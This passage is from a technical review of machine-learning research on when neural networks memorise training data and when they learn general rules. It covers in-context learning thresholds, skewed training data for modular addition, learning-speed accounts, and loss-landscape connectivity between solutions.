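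The specialised solution also does better on the training tasks. Fewer than ten examples cannot determine ten unknown numbers, so the standard general method, least squares, does poorly on short inputs. A network specialised for w close to v does much better. Even an ideal statistical learner given the training distribution would assign no weight to tasks outside the cap, however many examples it saw. Above 120 degrees, however, the networks did better outside the cap than this ideal learner would, a surprising result that Goddard and colleagues leave unexplained.

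*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on tasks of this type. The error depends on how much the training tasks and the test tasks vary in each direction. A simple measure of the mismatch is the ratio of test variance to training variance, averaged over all directions. Suppose there are two directions, with training variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If the test tasks have the same variances, the mismatch is 1. If they instead have a variance of 2 in one direction and none in the other, the mismatch is 0.53 when they vary in the first direction and 10 when they vary in the second.

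The exact formula is more complicated but also penalises directions that the training tasks rarely use. More training tasks lower the error when training and test tasks are well aligned, but can raise it when the test tasks lie in those rarely used directions. An intuitive reason is that with a larger sample, the network learns more precisely which directions it can neglect. The theory assumes that tasks are spread symmetrically around zero, so it does not directly describe a cap, but it does show that more tasks can strengthen specialisation.

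### When variety spreads the data thin

Goddard and colleagues also found that a wide cap with few tasks gave poor results even inside the cap. The tasks were too far apart for the network to learn what lies between them. Something similar may explain why Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, found more memorisation with more diverse data.

Researchers trained generators with 323 million weights to produce 3D shapes from text descriptions. Each training set contained 50,000 shapes, drawn from the 16, 32, 64 or 100 most common object classes in a larger collection. To measure memorisation, they compared how close 2,500 generated shapes and 2,500 real shapes held out from training were to their nearest training shapes. If the generated shapes are typically closer, the generator is copying. Copying increased moderately as the number of classes rose from 16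 to 100, while the quality of the shapes hardly changed between 32 and 100 classes.

With a fixed total, adding classes leaves fewer examples of each, and the average falls from 3,125 shapes per class to 500. Examples of chairs probably reveal little about the shapes of aeroplanes, so a new class gives the network something else to learn instead of more evidence for a rule it is already learning. In the experiment by Behnia and colleagues, by contrast, each new template contains the same facts. Other results from Pu and colleagues fit this explanation. Larger training sets reduced copying, and more detailed text descriptions, which each match fewer training shapes, increased it.

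The measure may account for part of the effect. When 50,000 shapes are spread over more classes, a held-out shape is likely to be farther from its nearest training shape. The generated shapes then look closer by comparison, even if the generator copies no more closely than before. Pu and colleagues also used descriptions from the training set as prompts, which they acknowledge can make a generator that generalises look as if it memorises. They contrast their finding with earlier work on image generators, in which diversity improved generalisation. That work used at most 2,000 small images from a collection with ten classes, so the conditions were very different.

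### Skewed data that makes long sums learnable

A training set can also represent the test inputs perfectly and still be a poor choice. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add up to 128 numbers modulo q. Every number in the test inputs was drawn at random. The networks learned nothing from training inputs drawn the same way, but they learned to add almost perfectly from inputs in which many of the numbers were zero.

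The next table gives their results for q = 257, with 10 million different training examples in every case. An answer counts as correct if it is off by at most 1, so guessing scores 3/257, or 1.2%. A sum's length is how many of its numbers can differ from zero. In the mostly long set, long sums are the most common, but short ones still occur regularly. In the evenly mixed set, all lengths are equally common.

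| Numbers to add | Representative | Mostly long | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 1.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **64** | 1.3% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| **128** | 1.3% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

The networks trained on representative data did not memorise it. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* that without some easier cases, even the training loss fails to fall within a practical amount of training. The comparison therefore concerns whether gradient descent makes any progress, and does not show that skewed data turns a memorising network into a generalising one.

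Short sums make progress possible because they contain the steps of the full task in isolation. In the mostly long set for 16 numbers, the probability that n of them can be nonzero is proportional to 1/√(17 − n), so about 15% of the examples are full-length sums and about 4% have only two numbers that can be nonzero. A set of 10 million examples therefore has nearly 400,000 sums of two numbers, enough to include almost every cell of the 257 × 257 addition table several times. A representative set of the same size practically never contains such a sum. Saxena and colleagues followed a network during training and found that it mastered sums with few nonzero numbers before longer ones.

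Filling the inputs with a fixed number other than zero worked equally well, and it likewise leaves fewer numbers that vary.

This training set and one that covers a single answer are both skewed, but a simpler rule fits only the second. If every answer is 3, a network that always answers 3 makes no errors. Similarly, if every task lies within 15 degrees of v, a network that assumes v makes only small errors. No such shortcut works for the mostly long set. Its short sums are easier, but they have many different answers, and a network that could handle only short sums would get most of the set wrong. The full-length sums still provide evidence for the complete rule.

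The proportion of hard examples also matters, because a training set with both easy and hard examples can still fail if the hard ones are too rare. Saxena and colleagues also trained networks on parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For strings of length 128, training only on full-length strings gave 50.0% accuracy, the same as guessing. An even mixture of all lengths gave 50.2%, and a mixture weighted towards long strings gave 99.7%. Full-length strings make up about 0.8% of the even mixture and 4.7% of the weighted one.

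Kikuchi and colleagues object that skewed inputs have a cost, because the network trains on different inputs from those it meets in the test. If δ is the average training error and ε the average error on inputs without zeros, they prove that the test error exceeds the training error by at least

ε · (1 − 1/q)ᴺ − δ

where N is the number of terms. With 16 numbers and q = 257, the factor in front of δ's counterpart ε is 0.94, since almost all test inputs contain no zeros. But the formula takes ε as given and does not show that it is large. About 14% of the mostly long training set consists of inputs without zeros, so ε can be at most about seven times the training error. If the training error is very small on the whole distribution, the test error must be small too. The practical cost is more likely that the network sees fewer full-length examples.

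Kikuchi and colleagues offer an alternative that makes the task easier without changing the inputs. They measure difficulty by how often a sum passes the modulus q and starts again from zero, which happens about eight times on average for 16 random numbers. The sparse method reduces this average by about a third. Their alternative changes the target to the sum modulo a larger number, Kq, in a fraction r of the training examples. With K = 6 and r = 0.4, the average also falls by a third.

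For 16 numbers modulo 257 and one million training examples, this method got 99.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 63.8% for the sparse method. With 100,000 examples, the figures were 93.0% and 11.8%. Skewed inputs are therefore not essential, and easier versions of the same rule can help even when the inputs are fully representative. But the comparison does not hold everything else fixed, because an answer modulo Kq also contains more information about the sum than an answer modulo q.

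## Can memorisation win simply because it is learned first?

Without weight decay, a network that has memorised its training examples has almost no error left to learn from. If it memorises them quickly, it may therefore never learn a structured solution that takes longer to form, even if that solution is still an optimum. A version of this problem occurs in Tian's lazy stage, but the most detailed theory of it concerns in-context learning. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) calculates how fast a small transformer learns to use its input and how much memorising the answers slows this down.

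### Storing labels or copying them

The experimenter first draws a list of K items. Each item is a random vector of 63 numbers with a random label, +1 or −1, that never changes. Every training input contains 100 items from the list with their labels, followed by a target, which is one of those 100 items repeated without its label. The network has to supply the missing label.

The network can store the labels of all K items in its weights (in-weights learning), or it can find the target among the 100 items and copy the label next to it (in-context learning). Both methods give the right answer on every training input, but only copying works for items outside the list. Nguyen and Reddy measured copying with inputs made entirely of new items, and storage with targets from the list that did not appear among the 100 items.

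Their transformer had one attention layer, which compares the target with the other items, followed by a network of ordinary hidden neurons. With lists much shorter than about 10,000 items, it stored the labels and failed on new items. With much longer lists, it learned to copy instead of storing the labels. The hidden neurons could fit a list of 10,000 items almost perfectly when Nguyen and Reddy trained them on their own, so they had not run out of capacity at that length.

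To explain the threshold, they treat storing and copying as separate parts whose scores are added. The storing part takes only the target as input. The context-reading part takes a weighted average of the 100 labels and multiplies it by a number w. Each item's weight is proportional to e^(β · similarity), where the similarity to the target is about 1 for the target's copy and about 0 for all other items. When β is 0, the copy has 1% of the weight, like every other item. When β is 10, it has 99.6%. Copying well therefore requires both a large β and a large w.

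Nguyen and Reddy assumed the split into two parts rather than deriving it from the transformer. They used this assumption to make predictions, then tested those predictions on the full transformer.

### How storing slows copying

Early in training, while w and β are small, gradient descent changes them according to

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here N is the number of labelled items in each input, and c₁ is the average probability that the storing part gives to the wrong label. c₁ starts at 0.5, when the storing part is guessing, and falls towards 0 as the storing part learns the list. Meanwhile, c₂ rises from 0.5 to 1, but this matters little while w is small.

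If w and β both start at zero, only w moves at first. It grows because even a plain average of the labels weakly predicts the target's label. The target is one of the 100 items, so guessing the more common label is right about 54% of the time. Once w is positive, β grows too. The factor e^β then makes both grow faster, so copying appears suddenly after a long wait.

Both equations contain the factor c₁. Once the storing part gives the correct labels a probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01, and w and β move in nearly the same direction as at the start but about 50 times more slowly. The network can still move towards copying, but storing the list has removed most of the error that would have driven it there.

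The total error signal over the whole of training therefore decides how far the context-reading part gets. If w starts at zero and β at a small value β₀, copying appears when

2 ∫ c₁ dt ≈ N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, the right-hand side is about 251. If the storing part learned nothing, c₁ would stay at 0.5 and copying would appear at about time 251. The theory gives no conversion from these time units to training steps. If the left-hand side levels off below 251 because the storing part has learned the list, copying never appears.

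Longer lists take longer to store, so they provide more error signal. Nguyen and Reddy trained the storing part alone on lists of 500 to 50,000 items and found that the total signal grows with list length K as roughly K^0.7. The signal needed for copying is proportional to N, so the threshold should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. The agreement is good evidence for the theory, because the 0.7 was measured in networks that had no context to read.

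The prediction that copying never appears is less secure. It requires the total signal to be finite, which Nguyen and Reddy inferred from measured curves of c₁. If c₁ eventually fell only as fast as 1/t, the total would keep growing logarithmically and copying would appear after an extremely long time. A finite experiment can hardly rule out such a slow decline. The theory also implies that copying always appears eventually if the storing part cannot learn the list perfectly. Some skewed lists have a similar effect, because many of their items are so rare that the network does not learn their labels, and these items continue to produce error.

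### Why random starts disagree

The time needed to learn copying falls exponentially as β₀ rises, so raising β₀ by 0.1 shortens it by about 10%. Near the threshold, such small differences decide whether a run learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained the transformer from about 250 random starts near the threshold. With a list of 9,666 items, runs either learned to copy fairly early or still had not after about 450,000 steps, with few cases in between. The error signal accumulates quickly at first and then levels off, so a run that does not reach the required amount early is unlikely to reach it later.

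In this model, the early loss landscape for w and β slopes towards copying from every small starting value. The runs that fail stop on that same slope. Runs on the same data can therefore end differently without starting in different basins.

A small change to the inputs does create a second basin. Suppose that every input contains exactly 50 labels of each kind. The more common label no longer gives a hint, and the equations become

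dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − 1)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

The point w = β = 0 is a saddle, where neither number changes. Near it, the sum w + β keeps its sign and grows in magnitude. If the sum starts positive, the network learns to copy. If it starts negative, both numbers become negative, so the network attends less to the target's copy than to the other items and reverses the sign of the average.

That strategy can work when the labels balance exactly, because the 99 other items then contain one more label of the opposite kind than of the correct kind, so reversing their average gives the right answer. But this signal is only 1/99 as strong as the one from the copy, and even a small imbalance between the labels outweighs it.

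Nguyen and Reddy tested the balanced inputs with about 20 random starts for each list length. The threshold rose greatly, and many more runs failed. Even with 31,336 items, three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy, and others stalled at intermediate accuracy. The number of items and the rule had not changed, so the difference came from how the labels were arranged within each input. The speed account therefore cannot treat the landscape as fixed. Here the data adds a worse basin but leaves the structured solution in place, whereas in the energy account the structured optimum disappears.

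### Generalisation that does not last

A network that has learned to copy can lose the ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on 20 images of each of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training. Every input included three labelled images of the target's character, so the network could always answer correctly by copying their label.

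The test for copying gave characters new random labels within each input. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling and the network slowly stored the training labels. An earlier study with the same settings found no decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

Copying declined more slowly when the network had more characters to memorise. Singh and colleagues compared two training sets of 256,000 images each. The network trained on 12,800 characters with 20 images each reached a higher peak and lost copying more slowly than the one trained on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. They suggest this may be because each character appears less often when there are more of them. A moderately skewed set, in which a few characters are common and many are rare, also delayed the decline. With an extreme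 skew, the network never learned to copy.

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, learning to copy reduces the storing part's error signal by a factor of about e^(−w), so storage becomes very slow but does not stop. This alone does not harm copying. Without any pressure towards small weights, w keeps growing and the network ends up able to do both. If training also penalises w by (λ/2)w², then w settles where

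w e^w = c₃/λ

where c₃ is an average measure of what the storing part has yet to learn. It is about 1 at the start and falls as storage improves. With λ = 0.001, w is 5.2 when c₃ is 1, but only 0.57 when c₃ has fallen to 0.001. The penalty removes the copying mechanism once storage has made it redundant. In this explanation, the speed of storage determines when copying disappears, but regularisation is what makes it disappear.

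This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty on large weights made copying last longer in their transformers, at least up to a point. Nguyen and Reddy had to penalise the attention layer more heavily than the storing part to make copying fade, whereas Singh and colleagues did not single out the attention layer. A general penalty also makes storage harder, and Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the results differ because the penalty's effects on copying and storage are hard to separate. Their model does not predict which effect is stronger in a large transformer.

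### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested the speed account by changing the speeds directly. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

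Depending on K and the stage of training, the network's predictions matched one of four strategies, which Gibson and colleagues call phases.

| | Counts single states | Counts which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimates from the sequence alone** | Rough prediction for any chain | Best prediction for any chain |
| **Recognises one of the K stored chains** | Rough recognition | Best recognition |

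Every network soon learned to count single states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then began to recognise those chains and failed on new ones. Networks trained on more chains suddenly learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what came next, which works for any chain. Learning this method took about the same time however many chains there were, whereas memorising the chains took longer when there were more.

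Gibson and colleagues then slowed the general mechanism by reducing the gradient for one component of the first attention layer, and the threshold roughly doubled. This is the cleanest evidence that speed alone can decide the outcome, because shrinking a gradient changes neither the network's outputs nor its loss at any setting of the weights. For a K between the old and new thresholds, training followed a different path through the same loss landscape.

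In another experiment, a later layer received the true identity of the chain. This sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The threshold moved in the expected direction, but the extra input also gives the network new solutions, so speed is not the only thing that changed.

Near the threshold, the outcome again depended on the random start. With 94 chains, some of the 64 networks learned the general mechanism early, and the rest had not learned it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a network that mixes the predictions of two mechanisms. The mechanism that currently predicts better gets a larger share of the mixture, and each mechanism's gradient is proportional to its share. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other mechanism stops learning, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

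The other threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, the network learns the general mechanism first but later memorises, because memorising gives a lower training loss. A network that has stored the K chains can identify which one produced a sequence and use its exact probabilities, which takes fewer observations than estimating the probabilities from the sequence. The loss can therefore still fall after the general mechanism has formed, and the network slowly switches to using the stored chains.

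Above 7,000 chains, according to Gibson and colleagues, the network cannot represent enough of the chains for memorising to be worthwhile. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions lowered this threshold tenfold. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long the general mechanism lasted. That time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it quadruples each time the gap between K and 7,000 halves. A different extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

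Learning speed therefore matters less here than the threshold at 94 suggests. Networks on both sides of that threshold end up memorising, but those on one side generalise for a while first. The long-run outcome changes only at the capacity threshold.

Modular addition is closer to the copying task in this respect, because a lookup table fits the training pairs no better than the rule does. So the slow return to memorising in Markov chains is no reason to expect a network to give up the addition rule for a better fit.

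### Fit against complexity

Research on such thresholds in the number of tasks largely follows *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). They used the kind of linear task that Goddard and colleagues later studied with spherical caps. Their version had eight hidden numbers per task and up to 16 inputs. They trained on a fixed random set of M tasks, and the number of training sequences did not depend on M.

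Raventós and colleagues compared the network with two ideal methods. The first averages over the M training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. The second is ridge regression, which treats all possible tasks alike and works just as well on new ones. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training sequences per task made the network behave more like the first method, while above the threshold they made it behave more like ridge regression. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger networks had a higher one.

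In a smaller transformer, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks, and the learning curves from runs of 500,000 and 2 million steps were similar. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network came closest to ridge regression after a number of steps roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, and then moved away. With more tasks, it was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Raventós and colleagues interpreted this as a sharp change in the method the network learns.

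Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same pattern as a gradual trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising method. After t training steps on a fixed set of tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. A method's complexity is estimated from the size of a compressed file containing its code and data. The constants γ and α, and a third one inside ΔC, are fitted to the network's behaviour.

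Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The advantage in fit grows with t, so the network later turns to memorising. The two are equally strong at

t* = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks lengthens this time for two reasons. The memorising method has more to store, which raises ΔC, and a larger set of tasks more closely resembles the full range of possible tasks, which lowers ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the time. In the experiments, the time did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

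The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs in three kinds of task with only three fitted constants. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula reproduced with a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks moved slowly towards memorising even with many training tasks, in a setting that only requires estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. If this holds generally, a task-diversity threshold measured in a run of fixed length depends partly on when the run stopped. Under the formula, generalisation can still last indefinitely if the two methods become so similar that ΔL is practically zero.

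The trade-off describes which behaviour prevails, but not how the weights change to produce it. It also applies only after an initial period, once both methods describe the network better than simpler ones, such as always predicting the average. So it can't explain the runs in which Nguyen and Reddy's network stored the list before it began to copy. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, although gradually lowering it made the networks follow the predicted course more closely at first and then slowed their move to memorising.

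Longer training favours memorising here because the memorising method fits the training tasks better, whereas it favours the rule in Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument, which also weighs fit against a penalty.

### Transience without a contest

One trained network can also use both methods. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers retrieved a stored task when the input matched one and worked out unfamiliar tasks from the examples. The internal activity for unfamiliar tasks lay in directions almost perpendicular to those for stored tasks, and the directions for unfamiliar tasks appeared only when the training tasks were sufficiently diverse.

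Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the temporary generalisation without competition between mechanisms. They studied the regression task of Raventós and colleagues in models whose features are fixed, so that training adjusts only how the features combine. With squared error, such a model has no local minima worse than the global minimum where training could get stuck, yet it still generalises first and then memorises.

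These models learn simple parts of the target before complicated ones. They first learn the average training task. Next they learn a term that multiplies each example's input by its answer and adds up the results, which gives a good estimate of the current task whether or not it was in the training set. Later terms depend on finer statistical details of the particular training tasks and pull the estimate towards the nearest one. The generalising solution is therefore an intermediate stage in learning the memorising solution.

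If this is correct, finer details of the training tasks should matter more than their number. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, always with 256 training tasks. They kept the tasks' average and spread the same and varied only their fourth-order statistics, which describe, among other things, how common extreme values are. Networks trained on ordinary random tasks soon began to memorise. When the fourth-order statistics were 30% as strong as in the ordinary tasks, memorisation began later, and when they were zero, the network was still generalising at the end of training.

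A model with fixed features generalised to new tasks after training on only four. Each training task was a list of three numbers, and the four lists, plotted as points in space, were the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The model had not begun to memorise after a billion samples, although the theory predicts that it eventually would. Four well-placed tasks can therefore delay memorising more than a larger random set.

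In this account, the order of learning still matters, even if no structured solution competes with a memorising one. It is unclear whether the account extends to the copying task, since Turnbull and Simon's analysis covers only linear regression.

### What the two accounts predict

The speed account and the vanished-optimum account both predict that a network trained on narrow data will memorise, but they differ on how the outcome depends on the path training takes.

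| Change | If memorising is only faster | If the structured optimum is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer training on the same data** | Helps only while some error remains | Does not help |
| **A different learning rate for all weights** | Little effect if steps are small | No rate makes the rule stable |
| **Slower learning in the storing part only** | Can lead to the rule | Only delays memorising |
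| **A start from structured weights** | The network keeps the rule | The network loses the rule |

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) provides an exact example of the right-hand column. Its model is a single attention layer, simplified so that its output is proportional to its 110 trainable weights. With squared error and weight decay, the loss has exactly one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The learning rate changes only how long this takes. With ten training inputs, each from a different linear task, longer training increased the error on new tasks while the training loss fell almost to zero. With 100 training inputs, longer training reduced the error on new tasks. Speed cannot explain the difference, because each loss has only one minimum for training to reach.

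In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a network that has memorised its whole list has no error left to learn from, so training it for longer achieves nothing even though the structured solution still exists. A long run that never generalises is therefore compatible with both accounts. If the network does generalise late, we know that training could still reach the structured solution after memorisation. In modular addition, late generalisation usually requires weight decay, as in Xu's experiments. The speed account can explain this, because weight decay leaves the network some error to learn from.

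Changing the learning rate for all weights together should not matter much in the speed account, because it changes the speed of storing and copying by the same factor. So Tian's result for M = 127, where a higher learning rate led to features that did not generalise, is not direct evidence for a race. A better test changes the speed of one part relative to another, as Gibson and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have done this for modular addition with scarce data, for example by slowing the output layer to give the hidden layer more time to learn waves.

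Theorem 5 is about a training set with only one answer. This case does not distinguish between the accounts either, because a model that always gives that answer has almost no error left to drive further learning, whether or not structured features are optima.

Starting from structured weights is the most informative test, but it needs some weight decay. A network that computes the addition rule exactly has no squared error on any part of the table, so without weight decay its gradient is zero and it stays where it is under both accounts. In the ungrokking experiments, which used weight decay, networks lost the rule when trained on small random training sets. A head start for memorising cannot explain that, because these networks had already learned the rule.

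## Are memorising and structured solutions really separate optima?

The memorising and structured solutions need not be separate optima of the training loss. If a network has enough spare neurons, both fit every training example, so both are global minima, and a continuous path of equally good weights can join them. Tian's separate peaks are in the energy function, which describes a single neuron during one stage of training. This is the main objection to the claim that narrow data removes the structured optimum.

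### Both solutions have zero loss

A network that adds exactly has zero squared error on every cell of the table, so it remains a global minimum whichever cells the training set omits. Removing cells leaves the weights with fewer conditions to meet, so more settings of the weights become global minima. This is true even when the training set contains a single answer. With cross-entropy, no finite weights reach zero loss, but the rule and the lookup table can both approach it as their weights grow.

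A wide network can also change from a lookup table to the rule without any rise in the loss. Suppose that some hidden neurons store the training pairs and the others are idle, with outgoing weights of zero. Changing the idle neurons' incoming weights to waves has no effect on the output. The outgoing weights of the wave neurons can then grow while those of the storing neurons shrink. When a fraction ε of this change is complete, the output is

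(1 − ε) · (lookup table) + ε · (rule)

Both parts are correct on every training pair, so the loss stays at zero throughout. On the blank cells, an ideal lookup table gives all answers the same score, so the network answers correctly as soon as ε is above zero. Held-out accuracy can therefore jump without the network crossing any barrier in the loss.

This path needs enough neurons for both solutions at once. Tian's network for M = 71 had 2,048 neurons, so storing each of its 2,016 training pairs in a separate neuron would leave only 32, while the real-weight construction for the rule needs 280. Other paths may exist in a network of that size, but showing that would take a different argument.

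Under Theorem 2, a single neuron loses energy as it moves from one frequency to another. The path does not contradict this, because a network can replace one feature with another by building the new one in an idle neuron.

### How weight decay breaks the tie

When two solutions fit equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights, as in Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument. The other is no longer a global minimum, but it may still be a local one, depending on how the penalty changes between them.

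The path above allows a direct calculation, if weight decay is too weak to disturb the fit. The output of a squaring neuron contains its incoming weights twice and its outgoing weight once. Halving all of them cuts the output to an eighth but the sum of squares only to a quarter. A small contribution from the rule is therefore disproportionately expensive. If the complete lookup table has squared weights A and the complete rule has B, the smallest total for a mixture is

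A(1 − ε)^(2/3) + B ε^(2/3)

The output of a ReLU neuron contains each kind of weight once, so both exponents are 1. The table shows the total when the lookup table needs a squared weight of 1 and the rule needs 0.5.

| Share of the output from the rule | Squaring neurons | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **One ninth** | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| **Half** | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| **All** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

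On the path from the lookup table to the rule, the penalty falls the whole way if the neurons are ReLUs, so the lookup table is not a local minimum. If the neurons square their input instead, the penalty first rises by 4%, which makes the lookup table a local minimum along this path.

The calculation assumes that the two solutions use different neurons and that the spare neurons start at zero. Real networks start with random weights in every neuron, and these weights already contain a little of every frequency. Xu's squaring networks left their memorising solutions under weight decay, so the small rise in the table does not block every route.

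### Does narrow data remove the structured solution?

Behnia and colleagues argue that it does not. In their experiments on recalling facts, the loss over all combinations of facts and templates is the sum of two parts, one for the combinations in the training set and one for the rest:

L(total) = L(training) + L(unseen)

The argument depends on the assumption that the network is expressive enough for some setting of its weights to reach the lowest possible total loss. That setting must minimise both parts of the loss, since an improvement in either would lower the total. It is therefore a global minimum of the training loss, however diverse the training data is. The assumption is reasonable here because the same network recalled facts in unseen templates after training on more diverse data.

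The pattern also held in a tiny version of the task, with three facts, three templates and sequences of six symbols. A one-layer transformer achieved perfect recall in unseen templates when each fact appeared in two templates during training, but not when it appeared in only one. A four-layer transformer did better on the less diverse data, but failed when the task grew to five facts and five templates.

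Behnia and colleagues leave open how diversity helps. It may remove non-generalising solutions from the set of global minima, or it may make the landscape around the generalising ones easier to descend. Removal cannot be the whole explanation. Even if each fact appears in nine of ten templates during training, a network with enough capacity could fit all the training combinations, fail on the tenth template, and still be at a global minimum.

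Tian writes that the data determines the optimisation landscape and that, with insufficient data, the local maxima become memorising solutions. This claim concerns a different objective from the previous one, so the two need not conflict.

| Objective | Complete data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|
| **Training loss alone** | The rule is a global minimum | The rule is still a global minimum, among many others |
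| **Training loss with weight decay** | The rule is best if it needs the smallest weights | A memorising solution with smaller weights can be better |
| **Energy of one neuron** | Waves are the only peaks | Some waves stop being peaks |

The addition table for M = 5 with only the answers 0 and 1 shows how both claims can be true. A wave of frequency 1 is not a peak of the energy on this data, so a neuron that climbs the energy will not settle there. But a network that already computes addition using both frequencies has zero loss. Tian's analysis is best read as a possible reason why training fails to find a solution that Behnia and colleagues show exists.

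They also tested whether training on narrow data would preserve a structured solution. They took a one-layer transformer that had learned from facts that each appeared in nine templates, and continued training it with one template per fact. The model performed perfectly at first, but then its recall, its placement of facts and its background predictions all got worse on unseen combinations.

If the structured solution is a global minimum, several factors could explain this result. The network may have started close to the minimum instead of exactly at it. Each training step also used a random batch of sequences, whose gradient is generally nonzero even where the average gradient is zero. The optimiser was AdamW, which normally includes weight decay. When the global minima form a connected region, small updates of this kind can move a network from the structured part to the memorising part,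 so further training does not necessarily preserve a solution that is a global minimum.

Freezing part of the network can help training find the structured solution. Behnia and colleagues copied the layers that encode input symbols and score output symbols from a network trained on diverse data, froze them, and trained the rest with one template per fact. After 10,000 steps, recall in unseen templates was 89%, compared with 48% for ordinary training. Recall was 5% when they copied only the input layer and 60% when they copied only the output layer. The narrow data was therefore compatible with a good solution, but finding one depended on copying both layers.

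### Starting points and paths

Early theory mainly concerned local minima worse than the global one. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that deep linear networks with squared error have none. Such networks have no activation functions, so the result does not cover the networks in this report. It also does not distinguish global minima that generalise from those that do not.

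Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that this distinction matters for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They trained image classifiers first on randomly labelled, altered copies of the training images, then on the original images with correct labels. On a ten-class dataset, an 18-layer network trained this way fitted all the correct labels but reached only 56.0% accuracy on new images. The same network reached 84.8% from an ordinary random start.

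The correct labels were the same in both cases, so the starting weights made the difference. When the network had first trained on random labels, it found a perfect fit close to where it started. Its weights changed by about 0.2 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random start.

Adding a weight penalty, randomly altered images and momentum raised accuracy to 95.3% for both starts. Momentum alone, which carries part of each step over into the next, gave 89.0% from the bad start and 89.2% from the random one, although it changes neither the loss nor its minima. Training from the bad start therefore did not have to end at the bad solution.

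Researchers test for separateness more directly by looking for a path between two trained networks on which the loss stays low. On a straight line, each weight changes steadily from its value in one network to its value in the other. The loss may rise along this line only because the two networks list equivalent neurons in a different order, so some tests reorder the neurons first.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of the language model BERT along straight lines between their weights. Each copy was trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. Some relied on shared words, so they accepted "the dog was scared by the cat" as a consequence of "the dog scared the cat". Others handled such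 cases better.

Loss stayed low along the straight line between copies with the same strategy, but rose to a barrier between copies with different strategies. In a similar test on duplicate questions, copies well inside one group moved further into it during training. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups are distinct local minima that can trap training. But they measured the loss on held-out sentences, and a barrier on a straight line does not rule out a curved path around it.

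In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) also looked for curved paths. They trained one network on images containing a small box whose position revealed the correct label, and it learned to use the box. Another network, trained without boxes, learned to recognise the object. No straight path with low loss joined the two networks, even after the neurons were reordered, but a simple curve joined them once the experimenters had trained its middle point. The networks along the curve did not all use the same strategy, since they responded differently when the box was moved to a random position.

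Lubana and colleagues also state that a path must exist between any two such minima if the network is large enough, which agrees with the construction from idle neurons. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "local optima" a misnomer for trained solutions because such paths exist. That conclusion is too strong for solutions trained with weight decay, because the weight penalty can rise along a path even when the loss stays constant.

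Yongding Tian and colleagues recently extended the search to modular addition. They found paths between transformers trained independently on addition modulo 97, along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results. They conjecture that all such solutions form one connected region. However, they measured loss and accuracy on the complete addition table, so both ends of each path were generalising networks.

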